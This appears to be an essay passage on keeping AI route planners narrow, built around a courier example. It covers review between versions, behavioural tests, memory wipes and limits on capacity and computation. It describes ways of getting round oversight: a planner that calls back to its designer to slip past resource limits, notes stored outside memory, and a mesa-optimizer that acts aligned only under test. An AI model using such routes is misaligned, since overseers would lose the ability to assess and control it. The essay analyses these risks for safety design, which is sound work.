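Suppose a courier company is choosing between two specifications. One requires a single planner that works in any city for ten years without replacement. The designer scores it on its total cost over about 3,650 mornings, averaged over cities *c*:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{3650} C_c\big(\pi(x_t, h_t)\big)\right]$$

Here x is the morning's order list, and h is everything the planner has observed in that city so far. The other specification requires a planner for one mapped city, which the company will replace after a month. The score for month *k* is the average cost of a single plan:

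$$\min_{\pi_k}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_k}\left[C\big(\pi_k(x)\big)\right]$$

The formula no longer includes the history because the company wipes the planner's memory after each plan. The work of adapting still has to be done, as the next table shows.

| Demand | Ten-year planner | Monthly planner | Who adapts if the planner is monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed conditions** | Copes with new vans, floods and laws | Works under the conditions of its design | The designer each month, and dispatchers in between |
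| **New instances** | Learns an unfamiliar city from drivers' reports | Receives an accurate map and a list of closures | The staff who update the map and the list |
| **Long deployment** | Uses what it has learned for years | Starts each morning with no memory | The designer, which receives the accumulated records |
| **New kinds of delivery** | Handles jobs nobody foresaw | Accepts only the kinds on a list | The people who revise the specification, then the designer |

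The monthly planner still leaves people some work during the month. Suppose bridges close without notice on four days a month, and each closure would delay five vans by 20 minutes. The company loses 400 minutes of van time a month if nobody intervenes, but only 80 if the first driver phones a dispatcher, who redirects the other four vans. A planner that learned from the first driver's report would also lose 80 minutes, so it would save only the dispatcher's time. It would be worth much more to a company with hundreds of surprises a day. The claim that users will pay for adaptive systems is therefore strongest where surprises are frequent and people cannot respond quickly enough.

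### How generality moves to the designer

If an AI system designs every replacement, the company as a whole still has an adaptive system. Let H be the records so far, and let D be the designer, which turns records into a planner. The plan for a new order list x is

$$y = D(H)(x)$$

This has the same form as Kirsch and colleagues' definition of a learning algorithm. If plans improve as the records grow, the designer and its planners together are a learner, even though each planner stays fixed and the learning is delayed by up to a month.

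Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and in such a system he places that ability in the development services. He adds that people may naturally call the process self-modification if new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to treat this as happening inside one system. An AI designer that installs its own planners every night could fit this description. Drexler's arrangement differs in practice because someone pools the data, tests the new version and decides when to release it.

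The designer needs only as much generality as the changes demand. If the streets change but the deliveries do not, a short script that inserts the new map into the old program would be enough. If this year's vans differ from last year's, the designer may also have to refit some costs. But if the company adds cargo bikes, chilled medicines and a ban on morning deliveries, the designer must write a new kind of planner, so it faces the open-ended class of problems that the specification excluded from the product's task.

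Many narrow jobs can together form a broad training objective for a designer. Replacing the planners of fifty cities every month gives 6,000 design jobs in ten years. Hubinger and colleagues describe a related effect in a system that learns to create network architectures for many problems. Because it must use a single policy for all of them, it has to compress what it knows, which may favour optimisers. They compare this to evolution, which selects DNA and shapes the brain only indirectly. A designer that makes planners for one city could store a solution for that city instead, but this is much harder to do for 6,000 varied jobs.

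Drexler replies that designing a system for a bounded task is also a bounded task. The designer can work with fixed computing resources and a deadline, and it doesn't need to act in the outside world. These limits are useful, but they restrict how much the designer does on each job, not how many kinds of job it can do. The company could also erase the designer's memory between jobs. The designer would then have to rediscover any design trick not preserved in the records, though it would keep any general ability it got from training.

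### Review between versions

Replacing the planner every month gives people 120 chances in ten years to examine a new version before installing it. They can run it on old orders, compare its code with the previous version's and refuse to install it. If only the map should have changed, any other change in the program is a warning sign. The ten-year planner's behaviour, by contrast, would keep changing between inspections.

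Frequent replacement also creates more chances for error. Suppose each new planner has a 1% chance of a dangerous flaw, and reviewers catch 90% of such flaws. The chance that at least one flawed version gets through in ten years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01\times 0.1)^{120} \approx 11\%$$

If reviewers grow complacent and catch only 30%, it rises to 57%. A flawed planner lasts only a month unless the next one has the same flaw. But the calculation treats the versions as independent, and a designer may well repeat a flaw that reviewers have already missed.

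Gwern expects users to check a tool less as they come to trust it, and describes how human oversight lost its value in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first people chose most of the moves. Later they mainly picked from the programs' suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Reviewers of route planners could similarly end up approving designs they can no longer improve or properly assess.

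Gwern's argument about speed is weaker here. Suppose a redesign takes five days of computing and five days of review. A faster AI designer would shorten the computing, but the review would still take five days. That would be far too slow for a trading firm, but the courier company needs only one version a month and can keep using the old planner during the review.

To make review more effective, Drexler suggests having several AI systems propose designs while others criticise and attack them. A reviewer who receives two rival planners and a list of each one's failures has more information than a reviewer who receives a single recommendation. This works only if the systems make different mistakes. Systems built on the same foundation model could all miss the same flaws.

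Drexler also expects research on better algorithms to need little human intervention because its results do not affect the world directly. Applications such as the planner would need much more guidance. But most of the generality is in the development services, so people would examine the narrow products closely and the general designer only lightly. This would be reasonable if the designer could affect the world only through the products people examine.

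### Tests on the finished planner

The simplest way for the company to test whether a finished planner learns is to check whether it improves within an instance. Testers simulate a city with an unlisted bridge closure and run the planner for many mornings. Performance might also improve because traffic eases, so they give one copy of the planner the drivers' real reports and another copy reports from unrelated mornings. If the copy with the real reports does better later, it has learned something from them.

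A small effect is easy to miss. Suppose learning saves two minutes a morning, while the total varies by about 20 minutes from morning to morning. If the two copies run on separate sets of mornings, testers would need about 1,570 mornings per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. In a simulator, they can run both copies on the same mornings, which removes much of the variation. The test still would not detect a planner's ability to learn if the planner needs more experience than it gets, or if the simulated city contains nothing for it to learn. It would also miss a planner that searches but does not learn.

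Another test is to give the planner instances outside its specification, such as a map of Rio or a fleet of cargo bikes. Good results would show wide competence, but bad results are harder to interpret. The planner may reject Rio only because the addresses have a different format, and its search routine might work there after someone changed three lines of code. Developers can also train a system to halt on unfamiliar inputs, which may prevent accidents but can hide an ability without removing it. Testers should therefore try the program's components separately and see how much ability a small amount of extra training restores. These tests will still cover only the kinds of instance that testers think of.

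Testers can also erase the planner's memory partway through a job. The robot hand slowed temporarily after such a wipe, which was good evidence that its memory held something useful. But a drop in performance does not prove that the planner had been learning, because it might only have lost its place in its current plan.

An unchanged score also doesn't prove that nothing carries over, because information can persist outside the planner. The planner might write "avoid bridge" in the delivery notes and read it the next morning. Its past routes also affect the records that the designer uses for the next version. Gwern points out that route-finding services such as Google Maps change the traffic they predict, because so many drivers follow their advice. Erasing a planner's memory would not undo such changes. To find out how much persists, testers would have to reset the notes and the simulated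 traffic along with the memory.

All these tests rely on the planner behaving the same way in testing as in use. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a capable mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective might learn to act as though it had the right one, which they consider one of the most dangerous possibilities. A short route-planning program is very unlikely to do this. The risk is more plausible for a planner that contains a large general model, and behavioural tests alone could not rule it out.

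### Limits on the objective and on the solver

Narrowing the objective removes a reward for generality but does not rule out a general solver. Limits on a planner's resources, by contrast, make some solvers impossible regardless of the designer's habits, and the company can enforce those limits after the design is finished. Measuring a program's size is also much easier than establishing that a narrow test has produced a narrow program.

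If the company wants to stop a planner from learning across mornings, wiping its memory is more effective than limiting its size. A planner with only 200 bits of lasting memory could still record which of 200 bridges are closed. Drexler notes that memory is physically distinct in digital systems, so developers can cleanly separate doing a task from accumulating experience. However, a wipe does not prevent learning within a morning or erase notes stored elsewhere.

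Drexler expects limits on capacity to keep out information that the job does not need, but they can also favour a short general method, as in the maze example. A street map of another city might take 50 megabytes and a route search only a few kilobytes. A one-megabyte limit would then exclude the map but allow the search, which would work in the other city once someone supplied its map.

Limiting run-time computation discourages search more directly. A planner with a hundredth of a second per plan might have to rely on stored routes and rules of thumb. The AI designer has to work these out beforehand, so the limit adds to its work.

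A planner can get around all of these limits if it can call on other systems. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool AI for the best plan within the available resources, the AI itself is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. In the courier's case, a designer might write a ten-line planner that sends each morning's list back to the designer and prints the reply. This planner is tiny, has no memory and does almost no computation, but it would probably score very well, and the company would have a general system planning its deliveries. The company would therefore also need to block or monitor the planner's connections. Drexler suggests that patterns of access can reveal what a system is doing. For example, a system that organises food production would normally consult services for cooking and delivery, but a request about making nerve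 poisons should raise an alarm.

The company can also restrict the form of what the designer produces. It could supply a fixed route-planning program written by people and let the AI designer fill in only the map, the van capacities and the cost of each road. The designer can then choose bad numbers, but however capable it is, it cannot add a learning rule or a connection to another system. Drexler observed in 2019 that people still had to define the set of designs that automated methods searched, and the fixed program leaves that decision with them. Whenever the company takes on a new kind of delivery, a person has to extend the program before the designer can help.
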